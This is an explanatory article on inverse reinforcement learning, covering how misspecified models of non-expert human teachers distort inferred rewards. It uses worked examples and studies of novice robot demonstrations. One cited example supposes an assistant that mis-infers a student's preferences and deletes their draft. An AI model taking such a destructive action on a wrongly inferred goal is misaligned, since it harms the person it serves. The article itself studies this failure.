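# Learning rewards from human teachers who are not experts

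## What reward inference assumes about the human teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that search for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, usually a person's. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the case in which the observed behaviour is already optimal. They wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Researchers have since inferred rewards from other evidence as well, such as a push against a robot's arm or a choice between two video clips. The term "reward inference" covers all of these methods.

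Behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. A driver who takes a detour may like the view, dread the motorway or be lost. To choose between these explanations, the machine needs a teacher model, which is an assumption about how the teacher's behaviour follows from the teacher's reward. The teacher is the person, skilled or not, whose demonstrations, corrections or comparisons the machine learns from. Most teacher models describe someone who knows the goal, understands the situation and can carry out the task, apart from some random noise. Many real teachers fit that description badly, and this mismatch is called misspecification.

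### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee from a kitchen counter to a desk with a laptop on it. The state $s$ is everything that matters at one moment: the mug's position, its tilt and how full it is. An action $a$ is a small movement of the arm. The transition dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, since a quick jerk may or may not spill coffee. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the arm takes each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions, dynamics, discount factor, reward and starting point make up a Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in this field.

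One run of the task is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

Many methods define the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where the features $\phi$ are measured properties of the behaviour. For the mug, the features might be progress towards the desk, time spent above the laptop and coffee spilled. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights $\theta$.

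One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

### Why not simply copy the teacher

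Instead of inferring a reward, a robot could copy the teacher's policy and do whatever the teacher did in the same state. This works while the robot stays in situations that the teacher has shown it. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a copied movement may carry the coffee over it, whereas a robot with a penalty for passing over laptops can plan a new route. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives this reason for inferring a reward: designers do not necessarily know where the robot will have to act, and a robot that has the reward can optimise it again under different dynamics or from a different starting point.

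Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate a teacher and using it to learn what the teacher prefers. Any reward that helps to produce good imitation is enough for the first purpose, even if it isn't the teacher's own. Learning the teacher's preferences requires the right reward, and a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour may be the wrong one.

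This flexibility becomes a drawback when the teacher errs. A robot that copies a novice repeats the novice's mistakes where the novice made them, whereas a robot that takes a mistake for a goal will use all its planning ability to pursue it, even in places the novice never went. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this misjudgment to a heavy preference for short-term rewards could conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

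### Three models of the teacher

The oldest model is optimality: in every state the teacher takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Ng and Russell turned this into a test that a candidate reward must pass. If the reward depends only on the state, it is the same whichever action the teacher picks, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation, is a condition on the next states alone:

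$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the teacher's policy. The teacher's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, and so do a great many others. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and their remedy is to prefer the reward under which the observed policy stands out most from its rivals, which a linear program can find.

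Assuming that the teacher acts optimally works poorly when the teacher makes mistakes. A similar, later method looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations beat every alternative by a margin, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no such reward exists when the demonstrator is imperfect.

Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, allows for slips by making better actions exponentially more likely without making them certain:

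$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better action. Suppose the arm can go round the laptop or over it, and going round is worth 1 unit more reward. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random. With $\beta = 1$ the teacher picks going round 73 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ more than 99 per cent. Increasing the difference in reward has the same effect as increasing $\beta$. If going round is worth 3 units more, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks it 95 per cent of the time. The model therefore assumes that people seldom make mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

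*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a model of this kind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a justification for the exponential form. It considers a person whose choices are, on average, within some distance $\epsilon$ of the best option, and finds the distribution over choices with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This distribution is given by the Boltzmann formula, with a smaller $\beta$ for a larger $\epsilon$. The result supports the model as the least committal description of someone whose average shortfall is known, but gives no reason to think that a particular person's errors have that shape.

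The third model, maximum causal entropy, treats randomness as something the teacher's policy collects along with reward. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the choice of action and $\alpha$ its weight. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what such a policy looks like when $\alpha = 1$. It has the form $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s))$, with

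$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{soft}}(s')\big].$$

These are the Bellman equations with the hard maximum replaced by a soft one. The formula is so similar to Boltzmann rationality that Hong and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but Skalse and Abate distinguish them. The difference is that $Q^*$ describes a teacher who may make a mistake now but will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas $Q^{\text{soft}}$ accounts for randomness in the teacher's later actions.

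An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how modeling a teacher's choice at each junction differs from modeling a choice among whole paths. Three equally good roads lead from A to B, but two of them share their first stretch and split later. A teacher who is Boltzmann-rational at each junction takes the separate road half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Their maximum-entropy model makes the probability of each whole path proportional to the exponential of its reward, so each road gets a third. The junction-by-junction probabilities change on the return trip, even though the roads are the same.

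Causal entropy differs from ordinary entropy when outcomes depend on chance. Ordinary entropy over whole trajectories includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the teacher, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it favours actions with uncertain, possibly dangerous results. In their example, the choice is between a long, sure path and a shortcut that may end badly, and a high enough reward at the end of the shortcut outweighs the small chance of getting there. Causal entropy includes only the randomness in the teacher's choice of actions, given the past and present. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the principle, applying it to very large populations of interacting decision-makers, and still describes the teacher as an "expert".

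### From behaviour back to reward

A teacher model runs from reward to behaviour. To invert it, the learner asks which reward would have made the recorded behaviour most probable. This is maximum likelihood. For $n$ recorded pairs of states and actions, and an assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, the estimate is

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta).$$

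Suppose a person guides the arm ten times, going round the laptop eight times and over it twice. Let $\Delta$ be the person's reward for going round minus their reward for going over. If we treat each run as one Boltzmann choice, the best fit has $\beta\Delta = \ln(8/2) \approx 1.39$. A learner that fixes $\beta$ at 1 therefore estimates $\Delta$ as 1.39, and one that fixes $\beta$ at 2 estimates it as 0.69. The runs determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, so the estimated strength of the preference depends on how skilled the learner assumes the teacher is.

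With many features and long trajectories, nobody can solve this by hand, but the gradient is easy to interpret. For a linear reward, it is the teacher's average feature counts minus the counts the model predicts under the current weights. If the teacher spends less time above the laptop than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes down. The learner then recomputes the policy and repeats the step until the two sets of counts agree. Gleave and Toyer prove that, for linear rewards, this procedure moves the weights in the same direction as a method that looks for the most random policy whose feature counts match the teacher's.

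A policy that matches the teacher's feature counts earns exactly what the teacher earns, whatever the true weights are, because the true reward is linear in the features. This guarantee is attractive when the teacher is an expert, but with a novice it ensures only novice-level performance in the environment where the demonstrations were given. It also covers only the noisy policy that matched the counts. It no longer holds once a robot fully optimises the learned weights, which was the reason for learning a reward.

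The best-known early application used teachers who were experts in the ordinary sense. Ziebart and colleagues collected satellite-positioning records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving, and modelled the road network with over 300,000 states. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4 per cent for a rule that picks the fastest route. These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, not whether the learned costs of turns and side streets match the ones the drivers had in mind. The filtering may well have also removed trips in which a driver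 got lost and went in circles.

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single best estimate. It starts from a prior and multiplies each reward's probability by the likelihood of what the teacher did, given that reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this approach. It represents the remaining uncertainty, but it is hard to scale to large problems and, like maximum likelihood, it depends on a model of the teacher.

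### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as choices

People teach machines in more ways than by demonstration, and each way seems to call for its own method. Jeon and colleagues show that one description fits most of them. Whatever the teacher does, the learner treats it as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, along with a grounding function $\psi$ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because the reward is defined over trajectories, and a shove or a spoken sentence is not a trajectory. The teacher then chooses with Boltzmann noise:

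$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

They call any feedback that fits this formula a reward-rational choice.

| Feedback | Options the teacher chooses from | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory the robot could follow | the demonstrated trajectory |
| Correction | every displacement of the arm the teacher could have made | the robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the displacement |
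| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | the chosen trajectory |

When the teacher pushes the arm away from the laptop at one moment, the method spreads that displacement along the rest of the planned path. It then treats the bent path as the one the teacher chose over the paths that all other pushes would have produced. With two options, the formula reduces to a logistic function of the difference between their rewards, which is the Bradley–Terry model used in training language models. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every other option.

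How much a single choice reveals depends on the size of the option set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can rule out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about whether the goal is worth reaching. A single demonstration also gives information about the goal, because the teacher has implicitly rejected every path that stops short of it. That extra information comes entirely from options that nobody displayed. The learner counts all of them as rejected, including any that the teacher could not have produced or never thought of. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set is risky for this reason.

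### Which rewards count as the same

A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would show which reward is the true one. Rewards usually aren't identifiable, but some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless and worth setting aside before asking how wrong a reward is.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no ranking of policies. Neither does potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds a payment for moving from one state to the next:

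$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be the mug's closeness to the desk. The robot now gets an extra reward for each step forward and a penalty for each step back. When these discounted terms are added up along a trajectory, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That term depends only on where the mug started, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. Two learned rewards can therefore look quite different and still rank every way of carrying the mug identically.

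Skalse and Abate prove that, besides positive scaling and potential shaping, only one kind of change to a reward preserves its ranking of policies. It shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if a fast movement spills coffee half the time, a reward that subtracts 2 for a spill ranks all policies the same way as one that subtracts 1 for any fast movement, whether or not it causes a spill. If a lid on the mug reduces spills to one fast movement in ten, the expected penalty for a fast movement falls to 0.2 under the first reward but stays at 1 under the second, so the two are no longer interchangeable. Rewards that differ only by positive scaling or potential shaping still rank policies alike after such a change in dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same.

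Two rewards meet a weaker condition if they share the same best policies. They may still rank the other policies differently, which matters when a robot can't follow a best policy and has to choose among the rest. Some differences that Gleave and Toyer mention are more troublesome because they change the best policy, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, so they can't be detected from the recorded data.

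### What the word "expert" bundles together

The formulas above assume that the teacher has a single reward $r$, evaluates every option correctly, and chooses the best option more often than any other. Each assumption requires a different competence, and a person can have one without the others.

The first competence is knowing what one wants. Someone who has never watched a robot arm carry coffee may have no settled view on how much speed to give up for safety. The second is understanding the situation, including the current state and the likely effect of each action. A good driver may lack this understanding in a foreign city. The third is being able to use both to plan actions and carry them out. A passenger may know where to go and understand the traffic without being able to drive.

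In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give cases in which the learner assumes people have knowledge or abilities they lack. In one, a person who wants a drink walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew the opening hours, it infers that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if the learner wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that the person places a high value on avoiding it. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. The first explanation is a failure of understanding and the second a failure of execution. The observed act is the same in all three cases, but it shows what the person wants only in the third.

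A person can misunderstand how something works and still act rationally. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), a study motivated by animal experiments, starts from the hypothesis that an animal chooses well according to its own internal model of the world, even when its choices look poor to an observer with a different model. Similarly, someone handling a robot arm for the first time may move it in ways that would make sense if the arm worked as they imagine.

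Different kinds of feedback require these competences to different degrees. Demonstrating how to carry the mug requires all three. A correction does too, but the teacher only has to execute a push at the right moment and in the right direction. Comparing two clips requires hardly any motor skill, but the teacher must still know what matters and see which clip has more of it.

The standard models treat all these different failures as noise, and a single number, $\beta$, sets the amount. Lowering $\beta$ makes the assumed teacher less reliable, but the errors remain random, and the more reward an error loses, the rarer it is. A beginner's errors need not follow either rule. Suppose a person wants the mug to go round the laptop but cannot yet steer the arm that way, and passes over the laptop in nine runs out of ten. The same calculation as before gives $\beta\Delta = \ln(1/9) \approx -2.2$,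 so for any positive $\beta$ the inferred preference is for passing over the laptop. This is a systematic error, meaning that it recurs in the same direction and so does not average out with more data. Ninety more runs like the first ten would only strengthen this wrong inference. Even much subtler mismatches can matter, since Hong and colleagues construct cases in which a tiny departure from the assumed model makes the inferred reward very inaccurate.

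## How poorly executed demonstrations change the inferred reward

A teacher may know exactly what they want and how the task works, but still demonstrate it badly because they cannot yet use the controls. Such a teacher lacks only the third competence, execution. This is the simplest kind of bad teaching to analyse, and a short calculation shows how it changes the inferred reward.

### A novice carries the coffee

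Suppose that two things matter to the person teaching the robot arm: the coffee should not spill, and the mug should take the short path to the desk. The teacher values each at 1 unit of reward. For every run the learner records whether the mug arrived clean and whether it took the short path. It treats each outcome as a separate Boltzmann choice by a teacher with $\beta = 3$. If the teacher succeeds in a share $p$ of the runs, the value that fits best is

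$$\hat r = \frac{1}{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A teacher who really had $\beta = 3$ would succeed at each aim 95 per cent of the time, and the learner would recover a value of about 1 for both.

The novice takes the short path in 95 per cent of runs but avoids spilling in only 60 per cent. The learner infers a value of 0.98 for taking the short path and 0.135 for a clean run, so the short path seems about seven times as important as avoiding a spill. These values can lead a robot to choose the wrong path. If it carries three mugs, it might have to choose between a short path on which all three spill and a long one on which none does. By the teacher's values, the short path gains 1 and loses 3. By the inferred values, it gains 0.98 and loses 0.41, so the robot takes the short path, and would do so even if it spilled seven mugs.

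| Share of runs without a spill | Inferred value of not spilling (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.53 |
| 95% | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.28 |

At 50 per cent the learner infers that the teacher doesn't care about spills, and at 30 per cent that the teacher wants them. A robot given the reward inferred at 30 per cent tips the mug whenever doing so doesn't lower its reward in some other way. In the top row, the teacher has a steadier hand than the learner assumed, so the learner makes the opposite error and infers that the teacher cares about avoiding spills 1.5 times as much as they do.

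### Which errors do damage

If the novice had succeeded 60 per cent of the time at both aims, the learner would have inferred a value of 0.135 for each. These values are far too small, but their ratio is right, so a robot that fully optimises this reward behaves as the teacher wants.

A teacher's errors rescale the inferred reward without distorting it only if they follow the Boltzmann model. Suppose the teacher values a clean run at 1 and the short path at 0.5, and the learner assumes $\beta = 3$. If the teacher's $\beta$ is actually 1, the success rates are 73 and 62 per cent, the inferred values are 0.33 and 0.17, and the ratio stays at two to one. If the teacher's $\beta$ is 3 but the controls reverse the intended outcome one time in five, the success rates are 77 and 69 per cent, the inferred values are 0.41 and 0.27, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The reversals are equally likely for both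 aims, but they bring the inferred values closer together because the learner expects mistakes to be rarer when more reward is at stake.

Errors that affect one aim more than another distort the trade-off between them, as they did with the tray. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, separate this distortion from random scatter by using two quantities for each teacher. The first, $\beta$, which they call precision, governs the scatter. The second, accuracy, is a deviation $\epsilon$ in the reward the teacher acts on, so the teacher behaves as if the reward were $r + \epsilon$. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, the novice's behaviour corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of −0.87 for not spilling and −0.02 for the short path. They intended $\epsilon$ for teachers who misjudge the reward, but unsteady hands produce the same record. A separate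 $\beta$ for each feature, as in Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), would describe the novice's behaviour equally well.

When a teacher makes a mistake more often than they take the right action, the inferred preference reverses. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, trace this to maximum likelihood, which tends to give higher reward to whatever the teacher does often, even when it is not the best action. In a choice between two outcomes, the reversal happens when the teacher chooses wrongly more than 50 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate prove a general condition for when it is enough that the best action is the most frequent one.

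### Why more runs from the same novice do not help

The learner's estimate of 0.135 for not spilling has a standard error of about 0.22 after 10 runs and about 0.02 after 1,000. The extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't change it, because the success rate it depends on is still 60 per cent.

As runs accumulate, a Bayesian learner grows more certain of the wrong value, 0.135. Under the true value of 1 and $\beta = 3$, a spill should occur in fewer than one run in twenty, but the novice spills in eight of every twenty. Every ten runs at that rate multiply the odds in favour of 0.135 over the true value by about 300. The learner cannot attribute the extra spills to clumsiness because $\beta$ fixes the assumed amount of clumsiness in advance.

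If a novice teacher improves with practice, more demonstrations help only if the learner gives the later ones more weight. A learner that weights them all equally fits an average of the teacher's early and later behavior.

### Slips that recur

The usual likelihood also assumes that slips are independent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard form, in which the probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given the current state. A slip at one step can therefore make a slip at the next step more likely only by changing the state.

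A beginner's mistakes often have a shared cause that isn't in the state variables. Someone who pushes the joystick too far does so at every turn. If the path has twenty turns, the learning algorithm treats this one habit as twenty separate choices to jolt the mug.

The same thing happens across runs. Suppose the novice either finds a good grip on the controls at the start of a session and completes all ten runs cleanly, or finds a bad one and spills in all ten. If 60 per cent of sessions are good, the average is as before, but ten clean runs in a row occur in 60 per cent of sessions instead of the 0.6 per cent expected if runs were independent. From a single session, the learner infers that the teacher would do anything either to avoid a spill or to cause one. A hundred runs from ten such sessions contain only as much information about the novice's average as ten independent runs, so the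 true standard error is 0.22, while the learner's formula gives 0.07.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people's actions depend on more than the current state. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, point out that the control device, the person's earlier actions and what has happened so far in the run may all influence what the person does. They trained two policies to copy demonstrators, one using only the current observation and the other also using a memory of preceding steps. When trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations of moving a drinks can between bins, the first policy succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the second 92 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurring slips, since memory may also help a policy stick to one of several ways of doing a task.

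### When a wrong β does harm

If all the data come from one Boltzmann-rational teacher giving one kind of feedback, a wrong $\beta$ only changes the scale of the inferred reward. The error becomes harmful when something else fixes that scale.

Teachers of mixed skill are one such case. Suppose an expert with $\beta = 3$ demonstrates only in situations where the coffee might spill, and a beginner with $\beta = 0.3$ demonstrates only where there is a choice of paths. A learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ for both infers 1 for not spilling and 0.1 for the short path. Each teacher's noise was harmless by itself, but pooling their demonstrations made the noise uneven. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn that when demonstrators differ in quality, standard methods produce an averaged policy that performs poorly if many of the demonstrations are bad. Their own estimate weights each demonstrator in proportion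 to that person's $\beta$.

The same problem can arise when one person gives two kinds of feedback. Steering an arm with a joystick is harder than choosing the better of two clips, so the same teacher may have $\beta = 0.3$ for demonstrations and $\beta = 3$ for comparisons. If the learner uses one value for both, whatever it learned from demonstrations will seem ten times less important than it should, relative to what it learned from comparisons.

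A prior over rewards also fixes their scale, because it specifies in advance how large the values are likely to be. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the teacher values a clean run at +1 rather than −1, and the novice then spills in three runs out of five. (Someone who spills 40 per cent of the time will do at least that badly in about a third of such sessions.) Each clean run multiplies the odds by $e^{\hat\beta}$ and each spill divides them by the same factor, where $\hat\beta$ is the value of $\beta$ that the learner assumes, so the five runs together divide the odds by $e^{\hat\beta}$. With $\hat\beta = 0.41$, which matches the novice's actual success rate, the odds fall from 9 to 6, and the learner still assigns a probability of 86 per cent to the teacher disliking spills. With $\hat\beta = 3$, the odds fall to 0.45, and the learner now gives more probability to the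 teacher wanting spills than disliking them.

### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the assumed $\beta$ matters. Their simulated teachers moved through a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles towards a goal, and the unknown reward assigned a value to each of four colours. The learners chose among 1,000 candidate rewards, all scaled to the same overall size so that a wrong $\beta$ could not be offset by rescaling the reward. One learner assumed $\hat\beta = 1$. A second first fitted $\hat\beta$ to the teacher, using five pieces of feedback for each of four rewards it already knew. A third had the true value. All three then received five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward.

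The measure was regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it could have done with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than chance. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted value gave much lower regret than the default and came close to the true value. Overestimating the teacher's reliability raised regret substantially, while underestimating it hardly raised regret but made the estimated weights less accurate.

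They explain the asymmetry by noting that the likelihood of the true reward, given one poor choice, shrinks exponentially as $\hat\beta$ grows. In the coffee example, if the teacher values a clean run at 1, a single spill has a probability of 0.40 under $\hat\beta = 0.41$, 0.047 under $\hat\beta = 3$, and less than 0.00005 under $\hat\beta = 10$. A learner with a high $\hat\beta$ must therefore find another reward that makes the spill look sensible. It will also be confident in that reward, since a higher $\hat\beta$ concentrates belief on fewer candidates.

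A perfect teacher's choices never become less likely under the true reward as $\hat\beta$ rises, so overestimation is dangerous only when the teacher makes mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low $\hat\beta$ does no harm when the teacher is perfect, because the true reward then has the maximum likelihood whatever $\hat\beta$ is. That claim is too strong. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward, and for a teacher who never spills, a value of 2 fits better than a value of 1 at every positive $\hat\beta$.

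Their advice is to underestimate $\beta$ rather than overestimate it when no good estimate is available. One of their experiments shows an exception. The learner chose which kind of feedback to ask for next, and the teacher was poor at demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$), average at stopping the robot at the right moment ($\beta = 1$) and very good at comparisons ($\beta = 10$). The default of $\beta = 1$ greatly underestimated the teacher's skill at comparisons, and using the correct values when choosing the questions made a substantial difference to the result. In a separate analysis, with the same $\beta$ for every kind of feedback, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low values of $\beta$ and less informative at high ones.

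In simulation, a fitted $\beta$ sometimes also helped with teachers whose errors were systematic. With teachers who both undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias. With teachers who were too optimistic about what would happen, fitting made no difference. Even a close fit did not guarantee that the learner would infer the right reward, since extreme short-sightedness could look almost perfectly Boltzmann-rational and still mislead it.

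Calibrating a single $\hat\beta$ can correct the scale of the inferred reward but not the proportions within it. In the coffee example, if the learner calibrates on the novice while knowing that both aims are worth 1, the best $\hat\beta$ is 1.24, a compromise between the two success rates. Dividing by 1.24 instead of 3 changes the inferred values to 0.33 for the coffee and 2.38 for the path, so the path still seems seven times as important as the coffee.

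Ghosal and colleagues ended with a study of seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Fitting $\beta$ helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Every fit required telling people which reward to pursue, which may be hard to arrange outside an experiment.

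### Measured differences between novices and experts

Most measurements of how far real novices fall short, and whether they fall short evenly, come from research on imitation, where researchers don't infer a reward. The measurements describe the demonstrations, but how those demonstrations would affect an inferred reward has to be worked out separately.

In 2021 Mandlekar and colleagues released demonstrations by six people who steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones. They graded two of the operators as experienced, two as adequate and two as inexperienced. Each operator gave 50 demonstrations per task. On two of the tasks, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a rod, the groups compare as follows.

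| Operators | Average steps per demonstration (can / nut) | Success of a policy without memory (can / nut) | Success of a policy with memory (can / nut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 143 / 185 | 83% / 59% | 99% / 66% |
| Adequate | 181 / 265 | 72% / 27% | 95% / 45% |
| Inexperienced | 304 / 357 | 57% / 22% | 92% / 39% |

The first column of figures is the most worrying for reward learning, because inexperienced operators took about twice as long as experienced ones. A model that treats them as nearly rational would infer a reward that gives little weight to time. Their slowness also gives them more influence if the likelihood adds up over time steps. For the can task, the inexperienced pair would contribute 48 per cent of the terms and the experienced pair 23 per cent, although both gave the same number of demonstrations.

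Extra demonstrations from weak operators sometimes helped with copying. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations of the nut task to the experienced pair's raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66 to 73 per cent, but lowered that of the policy without memory from 59 to 47 per cent. These rates measure only how often the nut ended up on the rod, which a policy can achieve without anyone knowing how the operators would trade speed against care.

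Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked people to use a simulated robot hand that followed their own hand movements to place a mug in a box. Everyone practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times, then did 100 trials. With the same view of the hand, six novices succeeded in 53 per cent of trials on average and four experts in 90 per cent.

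If a learner with $\beta = 3$ treated each trial as a choice between putting the mug in the box and not doing so, it would assign success a value of 0.04 for the novices and 0.73 for the experts, though both groups had the same instructions. The novices' success rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Given that average and spread, at least one of the six novices must have failed more than half the time, and the learner would infer that this person wanted to keep the mug out of the box.

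The novices moved the hand about 30 per cent further than the experts and the fingers 32 per cent further, but turned the wrist 59 per cent more. If a reward inferred from the novices' demonstrations had a separate penalty for each kind of movement, it would therefore understate the penalty for turning the wrist by more than it understated the others. The groups were small, and Yamaguchi and colleagues report the differences between operators without statistical tests.

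Part of the error came from the display. Six other novices saw the hand as a set of points, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 74 per cent of trials. The learner's formula would give them a value of 0.34, eight times that of the first group. A teacher's error rate, and therefore the right $\beta$, depends on the interface as well as the person, so a value calibrated on one set of controls may not suit another.

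Discarding failed runs does not remove all the differences between experts' and novices' demonstrations. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. With the ordinary view of the hand, the policy trained on the experts' successes placed the mug within 400 steps about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for the one trained on the novices' successes. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) describe successful runs that can contain inefficient motion, repeated corrections, and stretches in which the robot works close to its joint limits. They score a run partly on how jerky it is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how long the robot stands still. Any of these could be a feature in a reward, and a learner told only whether the task succeeded would have no basis for discounting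 them. Filtering by success also removes the runs that show the error rate. If the learner kept only the runs in which the coffee stayed in the mug, the novice would appear never to spill, and the learner would put no upper limit on how much the novice cares about spills.

People with no technical background can give even worse demonstrations. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) reports on five participants aged 31 to 61 who did not play video games and had no technical training. Each gave 10 to 20 demonstrations after a short tutorial. Some left out parts of the task, and many of the recordings were so corrupted that policies trained on them often never succeeded. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people, most with no experience of steering a robot arm by gestures, taught a real arm by several methods. About 4 per cent of the demonstrations were unsafe to replay because they could have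 damaged the robot or the equipment.

A demonstration can be unsuitable even when the teacher makes no mistake. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The operator may succeed every time, but the spoon tends to slip when the robot tries the same grip on its own. A reward learner's data would show a consistent preference for that grip and no failures as evidence against it.

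These studies probably understate how hard it is to teach a robot at home. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations with non-experts have taken place in laboratories with a robotics experimenter in the room. Their participants were care providers who taught a robot in a home over several visits without live help from an expert. Safety concerns also limit the evidence, because letting lay users make mistakes with a real robot can be risky. For this reason, *Good in Bad (GiB)* tested its real robot with bad demonstrations from two of its own authors, who imitated common mistakes.

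## Teachers with false beliefs or poor planning

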